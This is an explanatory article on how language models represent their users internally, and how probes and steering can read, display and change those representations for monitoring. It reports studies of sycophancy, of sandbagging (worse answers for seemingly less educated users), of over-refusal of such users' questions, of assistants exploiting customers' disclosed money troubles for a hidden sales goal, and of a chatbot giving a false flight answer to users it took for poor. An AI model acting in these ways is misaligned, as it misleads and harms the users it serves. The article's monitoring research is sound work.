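# Internal user models in language models as targets for monitoring and control

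## What a user model is, and how it can be read and changed

A user model is the information about the current user that a language model holds in its activations (the numbers it computes as it reads and writes) and that can influence its answers. It may concern the user's gender, age, education or beliefs, or what the user would like to hear. These inferences arise in training rather than through explicit programming, and users normally never see them. Researchers can now read some of them with simple classifiers and change them while the model is answering. That makes user models a possible target for monitoring, since they might reveal flattery or manipulation that the text alone does not.

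Portuguese can show a small part of a chatbot's user model because speakers often have to choose a grammatical gender for the person they are addressing. For example, "ready" is *pronto* for a man and *pronta* for a woman. *The System Model and the User Model* (Viégas and Wattenberg, 2023) describes a conversation in which ChatGPT started with masculine forms and kept using them when the user asked for help picking clothes for a formal event. It switched to feminine forms after the user mentioned that she was thinking of wearing a dress.

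The switch alone proves little about what happens inside the network. Viégas and Wattenberg pointed out that any system fitted to the statistics of written text might do the same, even a huge table of which words tend to follow which. They guessed that ChatGPT has a feature for the user's gender, that the word "dress" flipped it, and that the feature is also present in English conversations, where grammar rarely reveals it. Checking this would have required looking inside ChatGPT, which they left to readers at OpenAI in a footnote.

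The dress is a case of implicit personalization, in which a model changes its answer based on cues about the user rather than facts they stated about themselves. *Implicit Personalization in Language Models* (Jin, Heil and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the term with the question "What color is a football?" The American spelling suggests a brown ball, while "colour" suggests a black and white one. The model first infers the user's background from the wording, then fits the answer to it. This helps the user in the football example, but the same process would harm someone who writes in a non-standard variety of English if it led the model to write them a worse essay.

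### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and sends the list through a stack of layers, each of which performs a computation learned in training. In most current models, each layer uses the list to compute an update, then adds the update to the list. This running list is called the residual stream. It has 5,120 numbers for each token in LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) used this model for TalkTuner, a display of what a chatbot assumes about its user.

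Layers can also carry information from earlier tokens into the list for the current one, so a dress mentioned three messages back can affect an adjective's ending now. After the last layer, the model converts the final list into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, and repeats the procedure. If the user's apparent gender affects the ending, some trace of it must therefore be in the activations at that moment. Researchers look for this trace as a *direction*, a weighted combination of all the numbers that goes up when the user is a woman and down when the user is a man, because probably no single number among the 5,120 means "female".

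### Reading: the linear probe

A linear probe is a classifier that looks for such a direction. It takes an activation vector h and returns a probability p:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and b is a constant. The product w·h multiplies matching entries and adds the results. The sigmoid function, sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), maps any number z to a value between 0 and 1.

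In an invented example, an activation has only three numbers, h = (1, 2, 3), and a probe for "the user is female" has weights w = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and bias b = −1.2. Then w·h = 0.6 + 1.6 + 0 = 2.2, and adding the bias gives 2.2 − 1.2 = 1. The probe therefore gives a probability of p = sigmoid(1), or about 0.73, that the user is female. The third number doesn't affect the result because its weight is 0, and it might encode something else.

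To train a probe, researchers collect conversations whose users have a known label, such as gender, run the model on them, and save the activations from one layer. They then adjust w and b until p is high for women and low for men, leaving the language model unchanged. It matters where in the text they take the activation. Chen and colleagues appended an unfinished sentence such as "I think the gender of this user is" and read the activation at its last token, where the model is about to name the attribute. This gives a clear signal, but leaves some doubt about whether the same information is active when the model is just answering a question about flights.

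A probe with thousands of weights can memorize its training examples, so it has to be tested on conversations it has not seen. Chen and colleagues trained on 80% of their conversations and tested on the other 20%. The simplest score is held-out accuracy, the share of unseen cases that the probe gets right. Accuracy is misleading when one group is much larger than another. With 90 adults and 10 children, a probe that always answers "adult" is 90% accurate. Two other measures, AUC and macro-F1, reveal this failure. AUC is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen child a higher "child" score than a randomly chosen adult, so random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Macro-F1 combines the share of the probe's "child" answers that are correct with the share of children it identifies, does the same for adults, and averages the two results equally. The probe that always answers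 "adult" gets an AUC of 0.5 and a macro-F1 of about 0.47.

A good score doesn't show what a probe has detected. In a 2024 talk, *From Victorian trains to chatbots, via high-dimensional geometry*, Viégas and Wattenberg described this problem as "a world model or a word model?" A probe for wealth responds to "I have a Rolls-Royce", but it might be responding to the car rather than its owner, so they compared that sentence with one in which the car belongs to a friend of somebody called George.

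### Changing: steering and projecting out

A probe can also pick up information that the model never uses. As Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, note, a representation can predict a behaviour without helping to cause it. The way to find out is to change the representation and watch the answer. Jin and colleagues thought in 2024 that interpretability research could not yet do this for a user's background, and they rewrote the user's message instead, for example from American into British spelling. That changes the words along with the inference. Steering leaves the words alone and adds a direction to the activations while the model generates its answer:

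h' = h + αv

The vector v has length 1, and α sets how hard to push. In the invented example w already has length 1, because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1, so it can serve as v. With α = −2, the activation (1, 2, 3) becomes (−0.2, 0.4, 3), and the probe's output drops from 0.73 to 0.27. That drop follows from the arithmetic, so any evidence that the push affects the model's behavior has to come from the text the model then writes.

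No value of α suits every case, because the size of the residual stream differs between models and layers. *Don't Ask* (2026), a study of numeric self-reports by language models, used three strengths for each model and concept and replaced any that garbled the text. In 30 of 32 combinations of model and concept, a second model acting as judge picked out the steered response more reliably as α rose. Too strong a push can also distort what the answer is about. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) steered models towards a user's demographic group and found that, as the push grew stronger, the group took up more of the answer until it contained nothing else. A steered answer that mentions women may therefore mean that the model now takes the user for a woman, or only that steering has added the topic of women to its output.

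Projecting out removes a direction instead of pushing along it:

h' = h − (h·v)v

With the same numbers, h·v = 2.2, and subtracting 2.2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) from h leaves (−0.32, 0.24, 3). The result has no component along v, so the probe returns sigmoid(−1.2), about 0.23, as it would for any other user after the same edit. The probe's output therefore no longer indicates whether the user is a man, but the model may still hold that information along other directions that the probe doesn't use.

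### Truth, belief and behaviour

Suppose a probe classifies the user as female during a conversation. A researcher can check this result against three things: the user's actual gender, the model's revealed belief, and the model's behaviour. The revealed belief is what the model assumes about the user, correctly or not, as shown by its answers to follow-up questions. A later method defines this formally. The behavioural check is whether the model's ordinary answers differ from those it would give a man.

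Neplenbroek and colleagues tested what happens when a user's stated gender conflicts with stereotypes. In one case, a simulated user introduces himself as a man and then asks about things stereotypically linked with women, such as clothing design. In such conversations, the probe on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, predicted the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time. When users asked directly what their gender was, the models generally did not name the stereotyped one. But when users asked for advice or a piece of writing in which their gender should matter, Google's Gemma 2 9B mentioned the stereotyped gender in an additional 7.8% to 26.3% of its answers, compared with conversations without the stereotypes.

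The gap was wider for race when the user had said nothing about it. After conversations full of stereotypically Asian food and hobbies, the probe on Gemma classified the user as Asian 98.8% of the time, compared with 7.4% after neutral ones. When asked directly, no model named the stereotyped group in more than 2% of its answers. The researchers had suspected that models might refuse such questions because of their safety training. An auditor who only asked the direct question would have concluded that the models inferred nothing, but the probe alone would not have shown how often the inference appeared in an answer.

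A probe used to monitor a model should show how the model represents the user, even where that differs from the truth, which is what a probe used for profiling should report. For example, if a model gives a man advice meant for a woman because it represents him as a woman, a probe that recovered his real gender from other clues would hide the mistake.

### Where the idea came from

Viégas and Wattenberg's 2023 essay was about interface design. They argued that a chatbot should display its internal state next to the conversation, much as cars have fuel gauges and ovens have thermometers. The display would show a "system model", the network's model of itself, which might indicate whether it is writing fiction or fact, and a "user model", its model of the person using it. The proposal rested on the conjecture that neural networks contain interpretable models of the world they deal with. The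 evidence for this included a small network that had learned a representation of the Othello board after training only on transcripts of the game. They acknowledged that the conjecture was controversial and that they had found no specific evidence of a user model in any large system. By the time they restated the proposal in *Dashboards for AI* (2025), they could point to probing and steering experiments, including TalkTuner.

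Earlier evidence that language models adapt to their users came from behavioural tests. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Perez and colleagues reported that Anthropic's models fitted their opinions to the biography a user gave, for instance to the user's politics. They also reported "sandbagging", in which a model gives worse answers to users who seem less educated. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023), Wei, Huang and colleagues reused three of the opinion tasks on Google's PaLM models and found that the tendency to match users' opinions grew with model size and with training to follow instructions.

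The sandbagging result had weaker support. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, objected that it rested on one set of questions, on users whose biographies bluntly said "very educated" or "very uneducated", and on models that outsiders could not test, with no baseline for comparison. They ran a fuller version on GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 8B. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions, all three models were less accurate for less educated users than when given no biography. On science exam questions, the drop for GPT-4 was not statistically significant. Claude Opus refused almost 11% of questions from less educated non-native speakers, compared with 3.61% without a biography. These models are long out of date, and some of the biographies were close to caricature. The experiments show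 that a description of the user changes the answer, but they did not measure activations, so they leave open how the model gets from one to the other.

### Sycophancy and manipulation

Sycophancy means agreeing with users, or telling them what they want to hear, at the expense of accuracy or candour. Researchers use the word for different behaviours. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* and separated deference to a user's position, such as agreeing with a false claim, from deference to the user as a person, such as unearned praise or feedback softened to spare someone's feelings. Of the 106 experts they surveyed, 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem, but the experts disagreed about which behaviours count.

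A model can agree with a false claim using only the message, but it has to infer something about the user before it can lean towards political views the user has not expressed or go easy on a writer who seems fragile. Shapira and colleagues give reason to doubt that factual sycophancy depends much on the user. They added a wrong answer to multiple-choice questions and varied who endorsed it. Four frontier models, including Claude Opus 5, followed an apparently credible outside source far more often than they followed the user. It also made little difference whether the models were told that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. However, an unsupported claim moved the models more when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party. These results suggest that a monitor that reads user models is more likely to detect sycophancy towards the person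 than capitulation on facts.

Manipulation means influencing users by exploiting their weaknesses or gaps in their knowledge, in ways they would not endorse if informed. Rational persuasion offers reasons and evidence that the listener can examine and reject. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, add that manipulation wrongs its target even when it fails, because it tries to bypass the person's reasoning. They count any bad decision that follows as a separate harm.

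The 2024 post *Language Models Model Us* argues that sustained manipulation requires a good model of the listener, because a con artist who says one unbelievable thing may lose the victim's trust for good. In its experiment, GPT-3.5 read about 300 words of a dating profile and correctly guessed the writer's gender 86% of the time and whether they had a college education 79% of the time. Its probability estimates for age and sexual orientation were no better than the population averages. The post did not measure credulity or trust, which would matter far more to a con artist than demographics.

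Cruder manipulation needs no such inference, because users often disclose their weaknesses themselves. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) had an airline's assistant advise a customer who said money was extremely tight and could take either a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. Without further instructions, the assistant recommended the refund in all 20 samples. With a hidden instruction to promote the voucher, it gave the customer's tight finances as a reason to take the voucher. Of 15 models tested across 540 scenarios, 12 used disclosed distress or financial strain in this way. In the nine open models, a plain sales goal raised exploitation by 10.4 percentage points more for customers who said money was tight than for those who said it was no issue. Customers who admitted to knowing little fared slightly better than those who claimed some knowledge, which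 would be surprising if the models exploited any weakness they could find. Jiang and colleagues examined only the conversations, so we don't know whether the models represented the customer as being in need or just reused the customer's words.

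## A dashboard that showed users what the chatbot assumed about them

TalkTuner, which Chen and colleagues presented in June 2024, was the first complete system to read a chatbot's user model, display it beside the conversation and let the user change it. It came out of Viégas and Wattenberg's laboratory at Harvard and implemented their 2023 proposal for such dashboards. It ran only on LLaMa2Chat-13B, a model Meta released in 2023, so its results may not hold for current chatbots. Anyone who builds such a display still has to find users with known traits to train it on and decide what counts as a correct reading.

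### Role-played users

TalkTuner tracked four attributes: age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Each had a few coarse categories, which for age were child, adolescent, adult and older adult. Training the probes takes thousands of conversations with users whose attributes are known. Such records are hard to get from real people, so Chen and colleagues used language models to generate 13,900 conversations. In each one, a model played a user with an assigned trait, such as being an older adult, talking to a chatbot, and the assigned trait became the label.

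A model playing a user can drift out of its role, leaving a conversation that doesn't support its label. To catch this, the researchers had GPT-4 read the conversations and classify the user, then compared its answers with the labels. This check can't show that real older adults write this way, because GPT-4 may share the stereotypes of the model playing the user. The check also works only if the text contains clues about the user, and later work found that the wording alone predicts the labels well.

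The researchers initially included a non-binary gender category but dropped it because both the generated conversations and the classifiers trained on them had problems, including a tendency to confuse non-binary identity with sexual orientation. The finished dashboard therefore had only two gender categories, so it would show the wrong gender for a non-binary user regardless of how the chatbot represented that user internally.

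### Reading probes and control probes

TalkTuner used separate probes to display an attribute and to change it. The *reading probe*, which supplied the percentages on the dashboard, was trained on activations from the end of the appended sentence "I think the [attribute] of this user is". The *control probe*, which supplied the steering direction, was trained on activations from the end of the user's message, just before the chatbot starts an ordinary reply.

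To compare how well the probes could control the chatbot's answers, Chen and colleagues wrote 30 questions for each of the four attributes, choosing questions whose answers might depend on that attribute. They steered the chatbot along each probe's direction and counted how often the answer changed as intended. The ranges below run from the worst result among the four attributes to the best.

| Probe | Where its activations come from | Accuracy on unseen conversations | Steering success |
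|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | End of the appended sentence | 0.94 to 0.98 | 0.80 to 0.93 |
| Control | End of the user's message | 0.91 to 0.96 | 0.93 to 1.00 |

The reading probes classified users slightly more accurately, but the control probes were better at changing answers. Even the least successful control probe worked on 28 of 30 questions, as many as the most successful reading probe. With so few questions, a difference of one or two means little for a single attribute, but the control probes' overall advantage in changing answers is clear enough.

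The likely reason is that the model has to produce a word such as "female" at the end of the appended sentence, but has to start recommending clothes or flights at the end of the user's message. Information about the user that is active at the end of the message is therefore more likely to affect the recommendation.

To see how this could happen, suppose an activation has only two numbers. The first mainly helps the model complete the sentence about gender, and the second affects which clothes it recommends. A reading probe might learn the direction (0.96, 0.28), because the first number cleanly separates men from women after the appended sentence. A control probe might learn (0.6, 0.8). Both directions have length 1, but a push of α = 5 changes the second number by 1.4 along the reading direction and by 4 along the control direction. The push along the control direction therefore has almost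 three times the effect on the clothes recommended. The steering results are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it.

The dashboard therefore measured the chatbot's assumption about gender along one direction in its activations, while a user who changed the setting pushed the activations along a different direction. Anyone choosing a probe to detect user models that affect answers also has reason to consider more than accuracy, since steering with the more accurate probe had less effect on what the chatbot wrote in this case.

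### Flights to Hawaii and a trip to the Maldives

Harvard Magazine's *A Dashboard for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes the project's best-known example, which came from an early version of the dashboard. A student asked the chatbot how to get from Boston to Hawaii. The chatbot offered both direct and indirect flights when the user's assumed socioeconomic status was turned up, but stated that there were no direct flights when it was turned down.

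One of those answers must be false, because the timetable doesn't depend on who is asking. A chatbot that assumes a traveller is short of money could reasonably list the cheaper connecting flights first, but here the assumption changed a statement of fact. A traveller who saw only the second answer would have no reason to suspect that the chatbot had tailored it, and might spend several hours waiting in an airport as a result.

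The student changed the setting but not the question, so the wording can't explain the difference. This single pair of answers shows that the chatbot can give a false answer when someone pushes its user model towards a low status. It doesn't show how often the chatbot does so for people with low incomes when nobody intervenes. The 30-question tests don't show this either, because they measured whether answers changed with the attribute, not whether the changed answers were true.

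Similarly, a participant in the user study who was planning a trip to the Maldives lowered the socioeconomic setting, and the chatbot suggested a shorter trip. This is harder to defend than suggesting cheaper hotels, because the chatbot made a decision about money that the traveller had not asked it to make, and didn't mention it.

### Nineteen people try it

Chen and colleagues tested TalkTuner on 19 people. According to Weaver (2025) in *Inside the Black Box*, an account from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, all of them were students. The study used three interfaces: an ordinary chat window, one with a display-only dashboard, and one with a dashboard that also had controls. This design separates the effect of seeing the user model from the effect of being able to change it.

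After six turns of conversation, the readings matched what participants reported about themselves 78% of the time. Accuracy rose during a conversation because each message added clues, not because the network was learning from its users.

The drop from at least 94% on role-played conversations to 78% on real ones has several possible causes. A model told to play an older adult tends to fill the conversation with signs of age, while a real older adult may just ask for a recipe. The probes may also have learned habits of the role-players that real people lack. Or the probes may have accurately read the chatbot's assumptions, some of which were wrong. A comparison with the participants' own descriptions can't distinguish between these causes.

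The readings were also right more often for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%). Both figures are below 78%, so they presumably average over earlier turns as well. A gap of nearly 12 points among 19 people is weak evidence about users in general, and it could come from errors in the probes or in the chatbot's own assumptions. Errors in the chatbot's assumptions would mean that women more often received answers meant for somebody else, while errors in the probes would only make the display less reliable for them.

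Participants mostly liked having the dashboard. Seven said it made the chatbot more transparent, and being able to change the settings gave people a greater sense of control. They also used the settings to expose biased answers, as with the Maldives trip. But some found it unpleasant. One participant felt discomfort at "thinking that AI is analyzing who I am behind the screen", and others worried about what a company might do with the information. Another would have preferred no user model, but wanted to see and adjust it if there had to be one.

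Seeing how the system worked reassured some participants, while wrong readings on the dashboard and stereotyped answers made others trust the chatbot less. If the chatbot gives worse travel advice to people it assumes are poor, a loss of trust doesn't mean the dashboard failed. However, the study recorded how participants felt about the chatbot, not whether they got better at telling its good answers from its bad ones.

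### A reading that was wrong about the man and right about the chatbot

The dashboard classified one male participant as female, and the chatbot suggested dresses to him. This reading counts as an error under the measure that gives 78%, but it apparently matched what the chatbot had assumed about him, because it explained the otherwise puzzling suggestion.

The user can correct the chatbot's assumption that he is a woman by changing its internal representation with the dashboard's control, or by telling it that he is a man. Retraining the probe to classify him as male would only have removed his one indication of why the chatbot was suggesting dresses.

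The chatbot's suggestion of dresses doesn't prove that the reading was right. Something in his wording might have led the probe to classify him as female and, separately, led the chatbot to suggest dresses. To check, one could keep his request the same, set the gender control to male and see whether the chatbot still suggests dresses. In the steering tests, changes of this kind succeeded on at least 28 of the 30 gender questions, which makes the user-model explanation plausible for him too, but confirming it would take a test on his own conversation.

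His case also shows why a single accuracy figure cannot describe a dashboard. A dashboard could score 78% because it accurately shows the assumptions of a chatbot that misjudges 22% of its users, or because it misreports the assumptions of a chatbot that judges every user correctly. Users who want to understand the answers they get need a dashboard that shows the chatbot's assumptions accurately, even when those assumptions are wrong.

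Chen and colleagues acknowledged the main limitations of their work. They trained the probes on synthetic conversations, studied one model and four user attributes, and recruited a small, well-educated group of participants. A user model may contain much more than demographics, including what the user wants to hear, but TalkTuner was not designed to display this other information.

### What to display, and to whom

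In 2025 the Berkman Klein Center brought researchers and practitioners together to discuss the prototype. Weaver reports that some of them thought certain probes reflected stereotypes more than insight, and that a simple interface might obscure a complex system. They proposed using real conversations in future studies and giving people access to the traits chatbots infer about them.

Viégas and Wattenberg had by then become more selective about what a dashboard should show. For example, they said the user's gender, one of TalkTuner's four attributes, may be useful to know but undesirable to display. A programmer might likewise feel insulted by an accurate estimate of their skill. For safety, they wanted prominent warnings, such as a light that comes on when the system's assessment of the user is negative, and they suggested pointing out sudden changes. They also warned that a malicious user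 might use the display to steer a chatbot towards harmful output faster, but thought the benefits would probably outweigh this risk.

A company could use the same readings against its customers. Jonathan Zittrain, a faculty director at the Berkman Klein Center, has described a car dealer's chatbot that has a confident estimate of how much the buyer will spend by the end of a conversation. He wants operators to tell users what their models "believe" about them and to let users correct it. The center's *What AI Thinks It Knows About You* (2025) quotes him as saying that correcting a stereotype depends on whether anyone can measure it accurately.

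*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) provides the best later evidence on how people react to such inferences. The researchers built a tool, the Reflective Layer, that uses a language model to extract facts from a person's exported ChatGPT history and then draws further conclusions from those facts. Eighteen regular ChatGPT users rated 215 conclusions about themselves. The tool works only on text, so it shows what a model could infer from their histories, not what ChatGPT had represented while answering the users.

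Participants reacted mostly with curiosity. They rated 77% of the inferences as accurate, and their average comfort was about 4 out of 5, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Inferences that were both intrusive and surprising were rated worst, with an average comfort of 1.74. Some of the discomfort came from wrong inferences, as with the man and the dresses. In one case, the tool treated a detail from a job description that a participant had pasted in as a fact about the participant. Viégas and Wattenberg tested for this confusion by making the Rolls-Royce belong to somebody else's friend.

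Other inferences bothered people because they were accurate. One participant saw no reason for the system to have information about her planning habits, and another objected to an accurate inference related to gender identity. Correcting these inferences would not help, and some participants instead wanted to restrict who could use the information. Participants were fairly comfortable with the AI company using it to improve conversations (3.75 out of 5), much less comfortable with advertisers using it (2.58), and least comfortable with its use by outside tools that act on a user's behalf (2.34). Users could change an inference within a conversation through TalkTuner, but the dashboard did not stop the information from being shared elsewhere.

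The dashboard also leaves out what the chatbot is trying to do with the information. In the study *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), participants talked with a chatbot called Day for a month, then saw the profile it had kept of each of them, along with its memories, communication strategies and goals for the conversation. Someone worried about manipulation would want to see the goals as well as the profile, since a chatbot that guesses a customer is short of money may offer a discount or try a hard sell.

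### Controls for preferences instead of identities

TalkTuner's controls awkwardly let a traveller ask for cheap hotels by presenting as lower class. In *Steerable Chatbots*, Bo, Xu and colleagues (2025) instead let users steer by preferences, such as budget versus luxury. They tested three designs on 14 people, using Google's Gemma 2 9B. In one, users set the strength of a preference with a slider. Another set it in advance by asking users to choose between pairs of answers, and the third adjusted it during the conversation based on how satisfied the user sounded.

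Participants rated their own preferences beforehand. Across the three steered designs, those ratings had a correlation of 0.44 with the preferences expressed in the chatbot's answers, compared with 0.11 under ordinary prompting. The better match did not significantly increase participants' satisfaction or sense of control.

The interviews suggest why one design would not suit everybody. Some participants liked the slider, while others preferred to talk and let the system work out the rest. Those who disliked the automatic design complained that they had no control over what it learned. One felt judged if it inferred a preference they didn't have, and others wanted to edit its conclusions. One person's pairwise choices produced a strong setting for budget gifts, so they had to keep asking for something more luxurious. Users can correct these errors more easily than a wrong guess about their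 class, because they know which gifts they want and don't have to accept a label for themselves to get them.

### Does a display improve people's judgement?

The review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) cites the dashboard idea as a way to help users decide how much to trust a chatbot. TalkTuner's study was too small to test this. The larger experiments that followed displayed the chatbot's own traits, such as empathy and sycophancy, so they are more relevant to Viégas and Wattenberg's "system model" than to the user model, but people reading either kind of display face much the same problem.

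Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, asked 80 people to write instructions for a chatbot that would give emotional support. Participants predicted how it would behave, and on 11 of 15 traits their predictions differed systematically from scores the researchers computed from its activations. Showing people the scores was partly meant to help them write better instructions, but those who saw the display revised their instructions no more than the others did. They did trust the chatbot more, which is a little worrying because some scores were not very good. When the researchers asked for a given level of a trait, that level accounted for 73% to 90% of the variation in the scores for empathy, toxicity and three other traits, but only slightly more than half for sycophancy and a third for hallucination.

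Their next experiment was much stronger. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, used Llama 3.1 8B and 246 participants. For each of six traits, they averaged the activations from responses that showed the trait, did the same for responses that showed its opposite, and subtracted the second average from the first. This gives a vector v, and the score for an activation a is

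s = (a·v) / ‖v‖²

where ‖v‖ is the length of v. A score of 1 means that a reaches as far along the direction as v itself does. The researchers took a from the last token of the user's message, the same place that TalkTuner used for its control probes. This allows the display to update before the reply appears.

Participants first talked to a chatbot for ten minutes without a display. For a second conversation, the researchers randomly assigned them to see no display, a fixed picture of the scores at the start, or a live display that also marked the trait that changed most after each message. Participants then rated the chatbot's traits, and the researchers compared these ratings with the average scores over the conversation.

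People with either display came 0.36 standard deviations closer to the scores than people without one, and people with the live display came 0.32 standard deviations closer than people with the fixed one. Both effects were modest, and the live display's advantage appeared only for the average scores, not the first or last ones. A fixed display can also go out of date. One participant's display showed a slightly empathetic chatbot, but the chatbot's empathy score turned sharply negative after a question about retirement savings and stayed negative for nine more turns.

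Without a display, people became more confident that they could predict the chatbot, although their ratings did not justify this. In the first conversation, their ratings were further from the scores after ten minutes of chatting than before. People who saw a display in the second conversation did not become more confident. This effect is useful in a dashboard, and better than simply raising trust.

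Answers counted as correct if they were close to the scores, but only some participants had seen the scores. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn argue that people could not simply copy the answer, since they had to judge the whole conversation and not a single turn. But the live display kept a history of each trait, so a participant could estimate an average by eye. The improvement shows that people can read and remember the display. It would show that they understood the chatbot better only if the scores were right in cases where the scores and the text disagree.

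One participant, who asked for advice about making friends and getting into audiobook narration, ignored the display and described the chatbot as "very kind and empathetic", though the empathy score was negative on every turn. The researchers treat this as a large error by the participant. They may be right, but the replies read as supportive, and the score may partly depend on the subject of the conversation. It was also negative on average for someone who asked about politics and retirement savings, which call for less sympathy.

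The sycophancy score raises a different doubt. Before the experiment, the researchers simulated conversations with messages designed to bring out each trait. Messages meant to make the standard assistant more empathetic raised the empathy score by 0.66, but messages meant to make it more sycophantic raised the sycophancy score by only 0.06. Either the messages failed to make the assistant more sycophantic or the score barely registered the change, and users could not tell which from the display.

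When the researchers wrote instructions for more or less of a trait, the scores did track the requested level, which accounted for at least 90% of the variation for each of the six traits. Three people rated a sample of those instructions, and their ratings differed from the intended level by about one point out of ten. But they didn't rate the chatbot's replies, so their ratings can't show whether the display or the participant was right about the conversation on audiobooks.

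## How much of a probe's accuracy comes from the wording alone

Chen and colleagues took the high accuracy of TalkTuner's reading probes as evidence that LLaMa2Chat-13B has a user model. But if a program that only counts words does equally well, the probes may be responding to phrases such as "my husband" or "my grandchildren", and their accuracy is weak evidence of what the chatbot inferred.

There is a serious possibility that the probes' accuracy comes from the wording alone, because the researchers told the role-playing models to make sure that each conversation reflected the user's gender, age, education or class. For 28% of the gender conversations, they also suggested that gender might show in how users referred to themselves or their partner. Some of the education instructions suggested mentioning a diploma or degree.

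### Text baseline, ceiling and headroom

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposed judging every probe score against two reference points. The text baseline, which Garg calls the floor, is the score a classifier gets from simple features of the text, without using the language model. The ceiling is the best score that the whole input allows. The gap between them is the headroom, and U is the share of it that the probe recovers:

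U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A probe that matches the text baseline gets U = 0, one that reaches the ceiling gets 1, and one that does worse than the baseline gets a negative value. For TalkTuner's gender attribute, the reading probe scored 0.94 and the text baseline 0.92. Garg had no way to estimate the ceiling for conversations, so he set it to 1, the highest possible accuracy. This gives U = 0.02 / 0.08 = 0.25, or 0.27 with Garg's unrounded scores.

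TalkTuner's test set for gender had 480 conversations, so the difference of 0.02, a quarter of the headroom, is only about ten conversations. Five more mistakes would have halved U. When the headroom is this small, Garg compares the scores directly instead of using U.

The model computes its activations from the conversation, so they can't contain more information about the user than the conversation does. But the model can use background knowledge to interpret the conversation. For example, a word-counting classifier can't link a memory of the moon landing to old age unless its training conversations made the connection, whereas a language model may have learned it elsewhere. A probe score well above the text baseline would suggest that the model had used background knowledge in this way.

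### TalkTuner's probes against word counts

For the text baseline, Garg counted single words, pairs of words and strings of two to four characters in the conversations that Chen and colleagues released, giving more weight to rarer ones. A linear classifier trained on these counts had the following accuracies on unseen conversations.

| Attribute | Text baseline (95% interval) | Reading probe | Control probe |
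|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 (0.97 to 0.99) | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Gender | 0.92 (0.89 to 0.94) | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Education | 0.97 (0.96 to 0.98) | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.96 (0.95 to 0.98) | 0.97 | 0.95 |

Every reading probe falls within the interval for the text baseline, and every control probe falls below the baseline, though only by 0.01 for gender and socioeconomic status. If anything, the comparison favors the probes, because Chen and colleagues reported the best test accuracy across all layers, which tends to inflate a score. *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of models that decide whether to intervene, avoids this by choosing the layer using only the training data.

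The clues were in what the role-played users wrote, since their messages alone gave accuracies of 0.91 to 0.98. Some of these clues were probably habits of the role-playing models. When GPT-4 read the conversations, it matched the age label only 88% of the time, mostly because it confused children with adolescents. A classifier using word counts was ten percentage points more accurate, presumably because it had thousands of examples of how these models write when playing children and teenagers.

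Garg tested this by training the classifier on conversations that GPT-3.5 wrote and testing it on ones that LLaMa2Chat wrote. Accuracy fell to 0.88 for age, 0.90 for socioeconomic status and 0.76 for gender, which Garg attributes partly to differences in the two models' style. That explanation fits age and socioeconomic status, where a classifier trained and tested on LLaMa2Chat's conversations reached 0.93 and 0.97. For gender, though, the same classifier reached only 0.77, so gender is harder to classify by wording in these conversations. They would be a good test of the probes, which would have plenty of room to do better than the classifier, but Chen and colleagues reported accuracy only for both sources combined.

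Garg concludes that the published accuracies cannot establish whether LLaMa2Chat has a user model. A chatbot with an excellent user model would get the same scores on these conversations as one whose activations merely preserved the words. To tell the two apart, researchers need conversations in which the wording doesn't reveal the attribute.

### Which other claims held up

Garg applied the same test to three other well-known claims, and parts of all three held up. Gurnee and Tegmark had trained probes to predict the coordinates of places from Llama 2's activations as the model read the places' names. For places in the United States, the spelling of the name explained 46% of the variation in location, and the probe on the largest model explained 86%, so the probe captured about three quarters of the variation that spelling left unexplained. For places in New York City, spelling explained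 33% and the same probe explained 36%, which is no evidence that the model has a map of the city.

The Othello network was part of the original case for dashboards, and a linear probe on it beat Garg's baseline with one of two sets of labels. A move in Othello flips some of the opponent's discs, so a model of the board has to keep track of flips. The baseline used only who had placed each disc and when, yet it identified squares as black, white or empty with an accuracy of 0.80, compared with 0.74 for a linear probe. When the labels were "mine", "theirs" and "empty", relative to the player about to move, a linear probe reached 0.99 and the baseline 0.81.

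The most useful lesson for user models comes from Marks and Tegmark's tests of their claim that language models represent whether a statement is true. In two sets of statements comparing numbers, wording predicted truth almost perfectly, so high probe scores within those sets are weak evidence for the claim. However, probes trained on those two sets were 97% accurate on statements about Spanish translations, while a classifier trained only on the wording of the same sets scored at chance. Other transfers failed. Probes trained on "larger than" statements classified only 7% of "smaller than" statements correctly in one model and 55% in another.

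### Moving the probes to real people's writing

Chen and colleagues ran one transfer test. They gave LLaMa2Chat five comments each from 3,044 Reddit users whose gender was known, and applied the probes without retraining them. The reading probe reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy for men and for women) of 0.85, and the control probe reached 0.70. This is better evidence than the scores on role-played conversations, because Reddit users don't share the role-players' habits.

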